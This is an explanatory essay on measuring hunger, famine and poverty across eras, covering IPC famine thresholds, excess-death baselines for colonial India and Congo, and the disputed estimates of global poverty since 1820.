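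Historians can't extend the survey measure to earlier eras, because the people who could have answered are dead. Food supply per head is the easiest series to extend, and the one by Floud and colleagues runs from 1700 to 1909–13. But this works only for countries with good farm records, and even there a historian has to use the same rules for waste, milling and animal feed throughout. Switching from Allen's figure for 1750 to the Floud figure for 1909–13 would make the English food supply appear to fall by more than a fifth, while starting from Broadberry's figure instead would make it appear to rise by nearly a third.

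## Comparing famines and counting excess deaths

FAO's estimates of undernourishment describe what people usually eat, so a famine that lasts a few months may barely change them. Historians compare famines mainly by *excess deaths*, the deaths above the number expected from an assumed normal death rate. These include deaths from disease, because hungry people often die of infections they would otherwise have survived. Deciding what death rate was normal is hard, and for colonial India that choice alone changes the total by more than 100 million deaths.

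### Magnitude and intensity

The *magnitude* of a famine is its total number of excess deaths, and its *intensity* is the severity of conditions among those affected. If the death rate in a camp of 50,000 people rises from 13 to 73 per 1,000 a year for four months, there are about 1,000 excess deaths. If the rate in a country of 100 million rises from 10 to 15 for two years, there are a million excess deaths, although a person's risk of dying at any given time is much lower than in the camp.

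China's 1959–61 famine killed more people than any famine in another country, but Our World in Data (2017) notes that its death rate was "modest" compared with Ireland's in the 1840s or Finland's in 1867–68.

Relief agencies look at intensity, because they need to know where people are in most danger. They use a five-phase scale from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, governments and charities. According to IPC (2024), an area is in famine, the fifth phase, when it meets three criteria:

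- At least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, which usually means far too thin for their height.
- At least 2 in every 10,000 people, or 4 in every 10,000 children under five, die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

If there is clear evidence for only two of the three criteria, analysts can still classify a famine "with reasonable evidence" when they judge that the area has probably met the third. The IPC classifies famines, but governments or UN agencies formally declare them. None of the criteria sets a minimum number of deaths, so a famine can be very local. In 2020, the IPC's review committee found that famine was likely in four districts of a single county in South Sudan.

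### Normal death rates then, emergencies now

Two deaths per 10,000 people a day is 0.2 per 1,000 a day, or 73 per 1,000 a year (0.2 × 365). The table converts the other death thresholds in the IPC manual the same way and adds some ordinary death rates for comparison.

| IPC phase | Deaths per 10,000 people a day | Deaths per 1,000 people a year | Places with ordinary death rates in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
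| 1–2: minimal or stressed | Below 0.5 | Below 18 | Nearly every country today |
| 3: crisis | 0.5–0.99 | 18–36 | Sweden in the 1750s (27) |
| 4: emergency | 1–1.99 | 36.5–73 | India in the 1880s (37.2) |
| 5: famine | 2 or more | 73 or more | None |

India's ordinary death rate in the 1880s was therefore just above the level at which an emergency begins today. It would have had to double to reach the famine threshold, whereas today's world death rate, about 8 per 1,000, would have to rise ninefold. Children were in even more danger. In the life table that resembles Sweden in the 1750s, about 2.3 per 10,000 children under five die each day, which is above the 2 at which the emergency range for that age group starts.

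The IPC manual allows analysts to use death rates only where a lack of food helps to explain them. An IPC analyst in the 1880s would therefore not automatically have declared an emergency across India, where many people died of malaria or cholera even in years with good harvests. But the comparison shows why it is risky to count how often people used the word "famine". An official in the 1880s who was used to 37 deaths per 1,000 would have used the word only for something much worse, while an agency today would raise the alarm at 37.

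Fixed thresholds can also be too high. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* reports that some researchers think the death criterion suits rural Africa, for which the IPC designed it, but not cities or middle-income countries. In a young population where 5 people per 1,000 normally die each year, the death rate would have to rise almost fifteenfold to reach the threshold of 73. By then, mass starvation could have been under way for months. The researchers suggest watching for earlier signs, such as falling birth weights or a jump in deaths at particular ages.

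### Famine findings in 2025 and 2026

Confirmed famines are rare under these rules. The *GRFC 2025 September Update* (2025) lists only four in the previous 15 years, in Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, and Sudan in 2024. It adds the Gaza Strip, where the IPC confirmed its first famine in the Middle East in August 2025. Michigan Public's *A declaration of famine is rare* (2025) reports the year's second finding, in Sudan in November. The *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026) is the tenth in an annual series and the first to record two famines in one year.

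Gaza's famine ended within months. The ceasefire in October 2025 let in more food, and on 19 December four UN agencies announced that no part of the territory was still in famine (UN, 2025).

The warnings in late 2026 are mostly about a *risk of famine*, the IPC's term for a realistic chance of famine if conditions get worse than expected, even though famine isn't the most likely outcome. allAfrica's *El Niño Adds New Hunger Hotspots* (2026) reports that the World Food Programme and FAO see this risk in 13 areas of Sudan until January 2027, and that the risk in Somalia has receded. allAfrica's *'Famine Is Never Inevitable'* (2026) reports that most people in South Sudan are in IPC phase 3 or above, and that several remote areas are at risk of famine.

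In two camps for displaced people in South Darfur, surveys found acute malnutrition in 38% and 30.8% of children, both above the famine threshold, and death rates were also high. Yet the IPC's review committee had too little survey data for a full analysis, according to allAfrica's *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine* (2026). A place can therefore be missing from the list of famines because nobody could collect the evidence. The aid cuts that have hampered hunger surveys are also weakening the data on these crises, according to an FAO official quoted by Schoenthaler (2026) in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*.

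The list of IPC famines is too short to show a historical trend. The system dates only from 2004, and the number of famines it confirms depends on how many places it covers and how well analysts can reach them.

### Famine deaths since 1870

The World Peace Foundation, a research institute at Tufts University, has compiled a list of famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. Its *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts their combined toll at about 140 million. The first two rows below use its estimates, and the others use approximate figures for world population.

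| | 1870–1970 | 1970–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Famine deaths | About 130 million | Under 9 million |
| Deaths per year | 1.3 million | About 170,000 |
| Average world population | 2 billion | 6 billion |
| Deaths per 100,000 people a year | 65 | 3 |

The average person's risk of dying in a great famine fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level. China's famine of 1959–61 accounts for about 30 million of the earlier deaths, but without it the risk would still have fallen to about a seventeenth.

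The number of famines changed much less. About five began each decade until the mid-20th century, and about four each decade after that. Europe has had no famines since 1950, while Africa had a great famine under way in nearly two-thirds of the years after 1950, up from a third before.

Famines had almost disappeared in the 2000s, but deaths from them have recently risen. The World Peace Foundation estimates that as many people died in the last five years of its data as in the whole of 1990–2000. Deaths per year were therefore roughly double the 1990–2000 rate, and because the world's population had grown, the risk per person was something like 60% higher. Alex de Waal, who leads the foundation's work on famine, writes in its *Famine Data Matters!* (2025) that he had hoped famines "would be consigned to history".

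Several features of the list affect these trends, not all in the same direction. The cut-off of 100,000 deaths stays the same while populations grow. In 1870, a famine that killed one in 200 people in a country of 10 million would have caused 50,000 deaths, too few to be listed. If that country has 60 million people today, the same death rate would cause 300,000 deaths, and the famine would be listed. The fixed cut-off therefore makes famines look more persistent than they were, so their steady frequency is weak evidence that the world has made no progress in preventing them.

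For death tolls, the cut-off can have the opposite effect. If six famines that each kill 50,000 people replace one that kills 300,000, the recorded toll falls to zero even though the same number of people died. But this can't explain most of the decline. Deaths since 1970 would match the earlier 1.3 million a year only if more than eleven famines, each just below the cut-off, had gone unlisted every year.

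Early records are also incomplete. A famine in a remote part of Africa in the 1870s may have gone unrecorded, and some recorded famines have only a minimum death toll. Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025), for example, uses 100,000 as a placeholder for the Ottoman famine of 1894–96, though the toll was probably higher. These gaps make the past look safer than it was, so the true decline may be larger. But journalists and officials at the time often guessed too high, and later demographic studies tend to lower their figures. Even if the recorded toll before 1970 were twice the true number, the risk per person would still have fallen by about 90%.

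A famine is also more likely to be listed if someone has estimated its death toll. An earlier list by Our World in Data included the 1972–73 crisis in the Indian state of Maharashtra, for which one study had estimated 130,000 excess deaths. It left out the Bihar famine of 1966–67 because nobody had a usable estimate of its death toll. Yet the economist Jean Drèze, who compared nutrition surveys, land sales and migration, concluded that Bihar had suffered considerably more than Maharashtra.

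The foundation also reports the intensity of famines since 1990, as 1 to 4 deaths per 100,000 people. This seems to be a rate for the world's whole population, since 3 to 5 million deaths over that period come to about 2 per 100,000 a year. The danger was far greater for people caught in a famine. Somalia's 2011 famine killed 260,000 people, more than 2,000 in every 100,000 Somalis.

### Colonial India: 50 million or 165 million

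Historians usually estimate excess deaths with a simple formula:

excess deaths = (observed death rate − baseline death rate) × population × years

Sullivan and Hickel applied this method to India under British rule. They took the death rate of the 1880s as normal, because reliable data begin in that decade, and found about 50 million excess deaths between 1891 and 1920. When they instead assumed that India before colonial rule had the same death rate as England in the 16th and 17th centuries, about 27.2 per 1,000, they found 165 million excess deaths between 1881 and 1920.

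An average population of 290 million roughly reproduces both results. Fifty million excess deaths over 30 years is about 5.8 per 1,000 people a year. Adding that to the 1880s death rate of 37.2 gives an average observed rate of about 43 for the three decades, which fits the 44.2 that Sullivan and Hickel give for the 1910s. Including the 1880s lowers the average for all four decades to about 41.5.

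| Baseline | Observed rate | Baseline rate | Years | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India in the 1880s | 43 | 37.2 | 30 | 50 million |
| Early modern England | 41.5 | 27.2 | 40 | 166 million |

The longer period adds nothing by itself, because the 1880s have no excess deaths when they are the baseline. The whole difference comes from lowering the baseline by 10 deaths per 1,000 people, which adds 2.9 million deaths a year, or 116 million over 40 years.

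In a 2022 article for Al Jazeera, Sullivan and Hickel wrote that around 100 million people had died prematurely, which is close to the midpoint of their two estimates. This figure corresponds to a baseline death rate of about 33 per 1,000, which was not the rate in either 1880s India or early modern England.

The 1880s are a reasonable baseline for asking whether conditions got worse after 1890, but they may have been unusually good years. They fell between the famine of 1876–78 and those of the late 1890s, and the earlier famine had already killed many of the frailest people. If the normal death rate was 40 per 1,000 people rather than 37.2, estimated excess deaths for 1891–1920 drop from 50 million to about 26 million. Sullivan and Hickel think British rule had already raised the death rate by 1880, which would make 50 million an underestimate.

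### Whether England is a fair comparison

The economic historian Tirthankar Roy rejects the English baseline. He points out that India's population had hardly grown in the centuries before British rule. Births and deaths must therefore have been nearly equal, so if Indians had many children, many people must have died.

India's excess deaths of 1881–1920 can disappear if the baseline is estimated from later data. The population barely grew between the censuses of 1911 and 1921, when the death rate was 44.2 per 1,000, so the birth rate was probably about 45. If the birth rate had been the same before British rule and growth close to zero, the death rate would have been about 44. The observed rate for 1881–1920 was 41.5, which is 2.5 below that baseline and works out at 29 million fewer deaths than normal.

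In England, women typically married in their mid-twenties and many never married, which kept the birth rate in the low thirties per 1,000. Because only about 27 per 1,000 died, the population almost doubled between the 1540s and the 1650s. In India, nearly every woman married, usually in her teens. If India had had England's death rate and almost no population growth, its birth rate would have been about 28, lower than England's. That is hard to believe without direct evidence. India also had more malaria than England and depended on the monsoon.

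Roy's reasoning doesn't establish a baseline of 44 deaths per 1,000 either. Estimates of India's population in 1600 are rough, and nobody knows the birth rate. Average growth over two centuries also combines normal years with disasters. If the annual death rate was 38 per 1,000 in nine years out of ten and 98 in the tenth, the average would be 44, although most years were much like the 1880s. A historian judging four decades that included several famines should still use the average of 44, since earlier periods of that length had disasters too.

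Sullivan and Hickel reply that labourers' real wages were higher before British rule and then fell, so people in earlier times probably ate better and died less often. Falling wages support the view that life got harder, but they can't be converted into a death rate, and high wages don't always mean low mortality. In England, for example, wages were high after the Black Death while outbreaks of plague continued. Higher wages in India around 1600 are therefore compatible with a death rate of 27, 37 or 44.

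The English baseline is the weakest part of the argument, and the 165 million figure depends entirely on it. The 50 million figure is much better supported, as long as it means deaths above the 1880s level.

### The size of the toll and its cause

Roy also disagrees with Sullivan and Hickel about who or what was responsible. Sullivan and Hickel blame British policy, including heavy taxes, the damage to Indian manufacturing and the export of grain while people starved. Roy puts more weight on drought and on how little governments of the time knew or could do, and notes that famines became rarer after about 1900, while Britain still ruled.

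A larger death toll doesn't make either cruel policy or bad luck a more likely explanation, because an excess-death calculation would give the same 50 million whichever had caused the deaths. Two epidemics may account for roughly half of that total. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 12 and 20 million people in India, and plague killed about 10 million more from 1896 onwards.

Even the influenza deaths in India could be partly the fault of British policy, because underfed people are more likely to die of influenza, and the pandemic killed a far larger share of people in India than in Britain. Policy and drought can also both contribute to the same death. De Waal's team sorted famines since 1870 by what triggered them and judged the great majority to be man-made in some way, but they stress that famines rarely have a single cause.

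Comparing places that had the same weather but different governments would give better evidence about the cause. The drought of the late 1870s also led to a famine that killed millions in northern China, which no European power ruled, so a drought could be catastrophic without colonial rule. A better government than the British one might still have saved many more people in India. A useful test would compare neighbouring districts with similar rainfall but different taxes, relief or access to railways.

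A counterfactual baseline would estimate how an independent India would have changed by 1920, and none of the baselines used for India does this. An independent India's death rate might well have fallen. If it had fallen from 37.2 per 1,000 people by just 0.1 a year after 1890, the estimate of excess deaths for 1891–1920 would be about 13 million higher.

### The war in Congo

Researchers have disagreed almost as sharply about the death toll of the war that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1998. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated in 2007 that the war had caused 5.4 million excess deaths. It asked a sample of households how many of their members had died and compared the results with an assumed normal death rate.

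The *Human Security Report*, a Canadian research publication, argued in its 2009/10 edition that this normal rate was too low. According to Our World in Data, the report estimated 863,000 excess deaths for 2001–7, when the surveys were better, compared with the Rescue Committee's 2.83 million for the same years.

The baseline explains nearly all of the gap. The Rescue Committee assumed that 1.5 people per 1,000 would normally have died each month (18 a year), the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The *Human Security Report* preferred 2.0 a month (24 a year) because Congo had been worse off than its neighbours before the war. In a country of about 55 million people, a difference of 6 deaths per 1,000 a year adds up to roughly 2 million deaths over six years.

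The result is so sensitive because most of the deaths would have been expected anyway. These figures imply an observed death rate of about 26.6 per 1,000, or nearly 9 million deaths in six years, and the excess of 863,000 is only a tenth of that. Lowering the baseline of 24 by 10% would almost double the excess, while raising it by 10% would remove nearly all of it.

The *Human Security Report* also made an estimate that assumed Congo's death rate, which had been falling, would have kept falling without the war. This raises the estimate to 1.5 million and is equivalent to using an average baseline of about 22. A fixed baseline is good enough for a famine that lasts a few months, but it is hard to justify over six years. For 2001–7, 1.5 million therefore seems a better central estimate than 863,000, although a country as badly governed as Congo was in the 1990s might not have kept improving.

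The surveys also had selection effects. Critics said the early surveys visited places where aid agencies worked or planned to work, and where more people were probably dying than elsewhere. The Rescue Committee replied that its interviewers couldn't reach some of the most dangerous areas, which would make the estimates too low. The two biases could partly cancel out, but nobody knows how large either was.

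The Congolese figures include people who died in the fighting, so they don't measure famine deaths alone. The Rescue Committee attributed less than 10% of all deaths to violence and most of the rest to malnutrition and illnesses such as malaria, diarrhoea and pneumonia. But a tenth of all deaths is about as large as the whole excess in the lowest estimate, so the choice of whether to count violent deaths also matters.

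### When the deaths themselves are uncertain

In Congo the dispute was mostly about the baseline, but sometimes researchers can't agree on how many people died. A South Korean charity interviewed refugees from North Korea's famine of 1995–99 and extrapolated from their answers to estimate 3.5 million deaths. The refugees came disproportionately from the areas with the worst hunger, which was why many of them had left. Researchers who used the country's 1993 and 2008 censuses estimated 240,000 to 420,000 deaths. The censuses came from a secretive government, but they covered the whole country. Our World in Data settles on a range of 240,000 to 600,000.

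Credible estimates of excess deaths in China's famine of 1959–61 range from 15 million to 33 million. The difficulty is knowing how many deaths went unregistered, both in normal years and during the famine. If officials missed a fifth of deaths in normal years but recorded all of them during the famine, perhaps because they were paying closer attention, the baseline would be too low and the estimate of excess deaths too high. If they stopped registering deaths when the famine was at its worst, the estimate would be too low. Correcting the death counts for only the famine years, or only the normal ones, can therefore make an estimate worse.

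High normal mortality can also hide a severe food crisis. In Niger in 2005, many people died and many observers described a famine, but the usual death rate was already so high that there was little measurable excess. The same would be true of much of the past. Excess deaths measure how much worse a crisis was than normal life, so historians comparing eras also need the baseline death rate.

### Reporting an excess-death figure

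A few habits would prevent most of these misunderstandings:

- State the baseline as a number and explain where it comes from. "Fifty million excess deaths" means little without "above the death rate of the 1880s".
- Give the dates, the area and the population, so that readers can repeat the calculation.
- Show the result with at least one higher and one lower baseline that informed people have defended. Don't average the results, because the average may correspond to a baseline that nobody believes.
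- If the period is longer than a few years, include a version in which the baseline changes over time.
- Give the excess as a share of all deaths. When it is only 10%, a small error in the baseline can double it.
- For periods of several decades, add the change in life expectancy, since an excess death can mean losing one year of life or sixty. By the stationary-population formula, the rise in India's death rate from 37.2 to 44.2 corresponds to a fall from about 27 years to 23.
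- Discuss the cause separately, with its own evidence. "Excess deaths under British rule" and "deaths caused by British rule" are different claims.

A fair report of the Indian case might read: "Between 1891 and 1920, about 50 million more people died in India than would have died at the 1880s death rate of 37.2 per 1,000. With a baseline of 40 per 1,000, the number would be about 26 million. Influenza and plague may account for half of the larger figure, and historians disagree about how many of the deaths a different government could have prevented."

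## Comparing incomes and poverty

Suppose a labourer earns 10 coins a week and spends them on 6 loaves of bread at 1 coin each and a yard of cloth at 4 coins. Two generations later, his grandson earns 14 coins a week. Bread now costs 2 coins a loaf and cloth only 1 coin a yard, so the grandson buys 5 loaves and 4 yards. How much the *real wage* (the wage adjusted for prices) has changed depends on whether we compare the cost of the labourer's purchases or his grandson's.

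| Basket | Cost before | Cost after | Change in real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labourer's: 6 bread, 1 cloth | 10 | 13 | +8% |
| The grandson's: 5 bread, 4 cloth | 21 | 14 | +110% |
| Bread only | 1 a loaf | 2 a loaf | −30% |

The wage rose 40% while the labourer's basket became 30% more expensive, so the wage buys about 8% more of that basket (1.4 / 1.3 ≈ 1.08). Measured by the grandson's basket, which became a third cheaper, the wage buys 2.1 times as much.

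Economists call an index based on the old basket a *Laspeyres* index and one based on the new basket a *Paasche* index. The old basket usually understates the gain, because people switch to whatever has become cheap. The new one usually overstates it, because hardly anyone would have bought 4 yards of cloth at the old price. A common compromise, the *Fisher* index, takes the geometric mean of the two, which here gives a rise of about 50%. But a man too poor to buy any cloth could once afford 10 loaves and can now afford 7. An index averaged from other people's baskets doesn't measure his loss, so a historian studying how the poor lived needs prices for what the poor bought.

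### Goods that did not exist before

A basket of goods from 1800 can't include a light bulb. Statisticians usually add a new good to a price index some time after it appears and track its price from then on, so the index leaves out whatever people gained by switching to it.

In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the economist William Nordhaus priced light itself instead of candles, lamp oil or electricity. He estimated that a worker in 1800 needed more than five hours' pay to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what a household bulb gives in an hour. By 1992 it took less than half a second's pay. Conventional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of around a thousand.

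Light is an extreme case, and families spent only a small part of their income on it. A loaf of bread feeds a person about as well now as it did in 1800. New goods therefore matter a great deal when comparing a Victorian clerk with a modern one, but much less when asking whether a family could afford enough to eat. Medicine is the main exception. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that could probably have been cured with antibiotics, which did not yet exist. Since many people now get vaccines and antibiotics free or below cost, death rates measure this gain better than incomes do.

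### How the 1820 chart was built

In January 2019, Bill Gates tweeted a set of charts from Our World in Data. One showed the share of the world's people in extreme poverty falling from 94% in 1820 to 10%. Pinker (2018) had reported a similar fall in *Enlightenment Now*, from "almost 90 percent to less than 10 percent".

The early part of the chart comes from Bourguignon and Morrisson's *Inequality Among World Citizens* (2002). They divided the world into 33 countries and groups of countries and took GDP per head from the economic historian Angus Maddison. If Maddison's figures for a country did not go back to 1820, they assumed that it had grown as fast as its neighbours. They then split each population into 11 income groups, using a similar country's distribution when they had no evidence.

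To compare countries, they used *purchasing power parity* (PPP), which converts money at rates that adjust for differences in general prices. They chose two poverty lines that roughly reproduced existing estimates for 1992, when 2.8 billion people were poor and 1.3 billion extremely poor. These lines correspond to about $2 and $1 a day in 1985 prices. Applied to 1820, they gave a poverty rate of 94.4% and an extreme poverty rate of 83.9%. The 94% in Gates's chart of extreme poverty therefore matches the higher line, not the one that Bourguignon and Morrisson used for extreme poverty. Martin Ravallion, a former World Bank economist who drew an early version of the chart from the same distributions, says "roughly four out of five" in Economics and Poverty's *How much progress have we made against poverty?*

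Bourguignon and Morrisson estimate that 83.9% of the world's population lived in extreme poverty in 1820. They report a standard error of less than one percentage point, which makes the estimate look far more certain than it is. They assumed that each country's GDP figure was typically off by about 10% and that these errors were independent, so they largely cancelled out across the world. An error that made every country look too poor in 1820 would not cancel out. Bourguignon and Morrisson also warned readers not to take their national income distributions at face value.

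The chart uses the World Bank's household surveys from 1981 onwards. Bourguignon and Morrisson's two lines give 55% and 31.5% for 1980, while the World Bank's figure for 1981 is 43%, as Hickel, Moatsos and Sullivan noted in 2024. Joining the surveys to the higher line therefore creates a false fall of 12 points in a single year, and joining them to the lower line creates a false rise of about the same size.

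Our World in Data has since built a different series. Our World in Data's *Data appendix* explains how its researchers estimated poverty from GDP per head and the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has it all). They assumed that incomes follow a lognormal curve, which gives:

poverty rate = Φ((ln *p* − *μ*) / *σ*)

*σ* = √2 × Φ⁻¹((*G* + 1) / 2)

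*μ* = ln(average income) − *σ*² / 2

Here *p* is the poverty line, *G* is the Gini index, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of income. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse function.

The world in 1820 is a rough example. If average income was $3 a day in 2011 prices, which is close to the usual estimate, and the Gini index was 0.50, as Bourguignon and Morrisson estimate, then *σ* is 0.95 and *μ* is 0.64. With these values, 85% of people fall below a poverty line of $5.20 a day, and 50% fall below a line of $1.90.

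The researchers used a poverty line of $5.20 a day for the years before 1980 and joined the result to the World Bank's $1.90 series. The higher line makes some sense because GDP includes investment and government spending, so a family's share of it is much larger than the spending the family reports in a survey. But the estimate for 1820 depends heavily on how many dollars of GDP are counted as equal to $1.90 of household spending, and nobody ran a household survey in 1820 that could establish that number.

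### Hickel's objections and the replies

In a *Guardian* article, Hickel called the story told by Gates and Pinker "completely wrong". He argued that most people before colonisation had little money but plenty of shared land, water, forest and livestock, so it makes little sense to call them poor. In his view, wage labour then gave them a measurable income, but this did not make up for what they had lost.

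In a reply republished by Resilience, Hickel also objects to combining the two halves of the chart, because Maddison's figures measure GDP, while the World Bank's surveys measure what people consume, including things they grow, hunt or receive as gifts. Sullivan and Hickel add an example from colonial India, where GDP per head rose by 27% between 1870 and 1921 while life expectancy fell by about 20%.

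Pinker replied to Hickel in *Is the world really getting poorer?* (2019), published on Why Evolution Is True. He calls Hickel's picture of the past "a romantic fairy tale" that lacks evidence, and says that child mortality, literacy and undernourishment have improved as well as income. He also lists countries besides China and India where poverty fell sharply, such as Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Vietnam. Joe Hasell and Max Roser of Our World in Data addressed unpriced goods in a 2019 reply, saying that historians who reconstruct GDP try to include the food that families grew for themselves.

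Modern data suggest that estimates of past incomes can make the past look too poor. In India, surveys found almost as much household consumption as the national accounts did in 1950, but only about half as much by the late 1990s. Anyone who starts from a recent survey and works backwards using growth in the national accounts will therefore underestimate past consumption. If the accounts show consumption growing fourfold when it really grew threefold, a family on $6 a day now will appear to have started with $1.50 instead of $2.

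Counting the goods missing from the accounts probably wouldn't show that most people lived comfortably. In the example for 1820, 85% of people were below the $5.20 line. To bring that down to 50%, the average income would have to be about $8.20 rather than $3, so the missing goods would have to be worth 1.7 times everything the accounts include. Firewood, grazing and wild food were valuable, but hardly worth that much to a population that already got most of its measured income from farming. Changing the poverty line has a larger effect, and the line is the weaker part of the chart.

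Pinker dismisses this problem, writing that "the trend is the same wherever you set it". Over two centuries the direction is usually the same, but the pace can be very different. *Global poverty* (2024), a review of long-run estimates, finds that poverty has fallen much more slowly if the line is set at the cost of a healthy diet and other basic needs. Moatsos (2022) estimates that 83% of people were poor by that standard in 1820. Lower lines give only slightly smaller figures for that year because most people were already below them.

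### Pricing basic needs

A PPP rate covers prices across the whole economy, but poor families spend most of their money on food. Suppose food in a poor country costs 80% as much as in the US, and services such as haircuts and domestic help cost 20% as much. If food and services have equal weight, the general price level is half that of the US. A worker who earns the equivalent of $1 at the market exchange rate then has $2 in PPP terms, but he can buy only as much food as $1.25 would buy in the US.

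Robert Allen, an economic historian, proposed a *basic-needs poverty line* instead. It is the cost of the cheapest local basket that meets set needs for food, clothing, fuel and shelter. The food part is a small optimisation problem:

minimise Σ *p*ⱼ*x*ⱼ, subject to Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every nutrient *i*

Here *x*ⱼ is the amount of food *j*, *p*ⱼ is its price, *a*ᵢⱼ is how much of nutrient *i* it contains, and *b*ᵢ is the amount of that nutrient a person needs. If maize becomes cheaper than wheat, the solution switches to maize, much as a poor family would.

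Allen tested several sets of needs. One combined the non-food basics with a diet of 2,100 calories, 50 grams of protein and 34 grams of fat. It cost an average of $1.84 a day in developing countries in 2011, almost the same as the World Bank's old poverty line of $1.90. Allen considered this too low because people on such a diet would lack many vitamins and minerals, and preferred a "basic diet" that also supplies half the recommended amounts of iron, vitamin C and several B vitamins.

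Moatsos extended this method to the whole world back to 1820 and estimated that 757 million people, or 76%, were poor in that year, as mentioned earlier. With a $1.90 line, the rate is 79%. Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2023) now uses Moatsos's $1.90 series instead of the series that gave 94%.

The similarity of 76% and 79% gives less support than it appears to, because both figures rely on the same incomes, which Moatsos projected backwards using GDP. The food prices start in 1924, so Moatsos used general price indexes to adjust the poverty line for earlier years. The cost of housing, fuel and clothing comes from ratios that Allen calculated for 2011. The method produces some surprising results, such as a higher rate of extreme poverty in Britain than in India in 1820, partly because the British line is close to $5 a day and the Indian one is about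 $1.90.

Allen's own historical estimates, which Sullivan and Hickel report, are far lower. These estimates use prices from the time and *social tables*, which list a country's classes with the size and income of each.

| | Moatsos | Allen |
|---|---|---|
| England or Britain | 80% in 1820 | 20–30% at most in 1290; 5–10% in 1688; none by the 19th century |
| India | 65% in 1820 | 23% in 1810 |
| United States | 26% in 1850 | No evidence of any in the mid-19th century, even among enslaved people |

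Two applications of the same idea thus give extreme poverty rates of four-fifths and zero for early 19th-century Britain. They differ partly because Allen assumes people needed fewer non-food goods before about 1840, when cloth and lighting were still expensive. Allen's figures for England deserve more trust because they use evidence from the time, though the compilers of social tables often guessed the incomes of the poor.

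The Indian figure comes from East India Company surveys in Bihar, which may not have been typical. For about 1600, Allen has only wage data, and thinks India's poverty rate may have been similar to that of the developing parts of western Europe. Sullivan and Hickel take this to mean a rate of 5–10%. Household surveys found a rate of more than 50% in the 1980s, so on these figures mass poverty in India is a product of the colonial era. Allen offers the Indian results as "provocations for further research".

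Putting Allen's rates into Moatsos's estimate lowers the world poverty rate from 76% to about 65%. Reducing India's rate from 65% to 23% removes about 88 million people from the world total of 757 million. Treating the whole United Kingdom as free of extreme poverty, which is too generous to Ireland, removes another 17 million. The world rate doesn't fall further because China alone accounts for 288 million of the original total. Moatsos thinks China's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 95%, and that range alone would put Moatsos's world rate anywhere from about 70% to 83%. The 90% figure is very hard to defend, but nobody has good enough evidence to replace it with a precise one.

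### China from 1990 to 2005

The two ways of drawing a poverty line usually both show that poverty has fallen over recent decades, but for China they show opposite trends.

| | 1990 | 1995 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1.90 a day | 66% | – | 19% |
| Below the basic-needs line, at official prices | 0.2% | 68% | 24% |

In 1990 the Chinese state still kept many food prices low. As it removed those controls, food became much more expensive relative to other goods. The basic-needs line rose with the price of food, while the $1.90 line rose only with general prices. Poor people in China spent much of their income on food, so their living costs rose faster than the $1.90 line.

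This explanation fails if Moatsos's doubts about the official prices are right, because a family that found no cheap rice had to buy something more expensive or go without. Moatsos therefore calculated a second scenario, which attributes all inflation between 1990 and 1995 to food and keeps other basic goods at their 1995 prices. In this scenario, almost 100% of Chinese people were in extreme poverty in 1990. Moatsos considers both extremes unrealistic and uses their average, 42%, but admits that this is far from a solution.

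Sullivan and Hickel keep the estimate that 0.2% of Chinese people lacked basic goods, citing research showing that China's socialist system was generally good at delivering essential goods and improving health. But ration coupons mainly served cities, and about three-quarters of Chinese people lived in the countryside. According to China's health ministry, about a third of children under five were stunted in 1990, compared with about a tenth in 2010. Disease explains some of that stunting, but it is hard to believe that only one person in 500 lacked basic goods. Poverty more likely fell than rose between 1990 and 2005, though probably by less than the World Bank's figures suggest.

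The Chinese figure also affects whether the world met its goal of halving extreme poverty between 1990 and 2015. Hickel and colleagues used the official Chinese prices and found a world rate of 21.2% in 1990. They put the 2015 rate at about 12%, assuming that food prices had risen in line with other prices, so the world narrowly missed the target. The world would have met it if the 1990 rate had been 24%. China had a little over a fifth of the world's people, so a Chinese poverty rate of about 13% in 1990 would have been enough to raise the world rate to 24%, and Moatsos's estimate is 42%.

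### Welfare ratios

For most places before 1820, historians have wages and prices but no income distribution. They therefore calculate a *welfare ratio*:

welfare ratio = (daily wage × days worked) / (cost of one person's basket × number of baskets)

A ratio of 1 means that a labourer's yearly earnings exactly cover his family's subsistence. Historians usually assume 250 days of work and, in recent studies, 4.2 baskets, one for each of four people plus 0.2 for rent. If a labourer earns 8 pence a day and a year's basket costs 400 pence, he earns 2,000 pence a year, his family needs 1,680, and the ratio is 1.19. The table shows how the ratio changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

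| Assumption | Welfare ratio |
|---|---|
| Standard | 1.19 |
| 200 days of work | 0.95 |
| 300 days of work | 1.43 |
| 3.15 baskets, the older convention, with half a basket per child | 1.59 |
| Two parents and four children | 0.79 |
| Wife and children add 30% to earnings | 1.55 |

Sullivan and Hickel call the figure of 250 working days a year arbitrary. They acknowledge that accounting for unemployment would lower their results, while including women's and children's earnings and food from common land would raise them. These errors may partly cancel out on average, but not for every family. A labourer whose ratio averages 1.2 over his life may still spend ten years below 1 while his children are too young to work.

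The wages also come mostly from institutions that kept accounts for centuries, such as monasteries and colonial trading companies. These were in or near towns and may have paid more than a farmer would. Judy Stephenson argues that historians have overestimated what London labourers earned between 1650 and 1770. The baskets differ too. Some contain 1,940 calories a day and others 2,100. Those for Latin America often include more meat, and some for India include fewer non-food goods.

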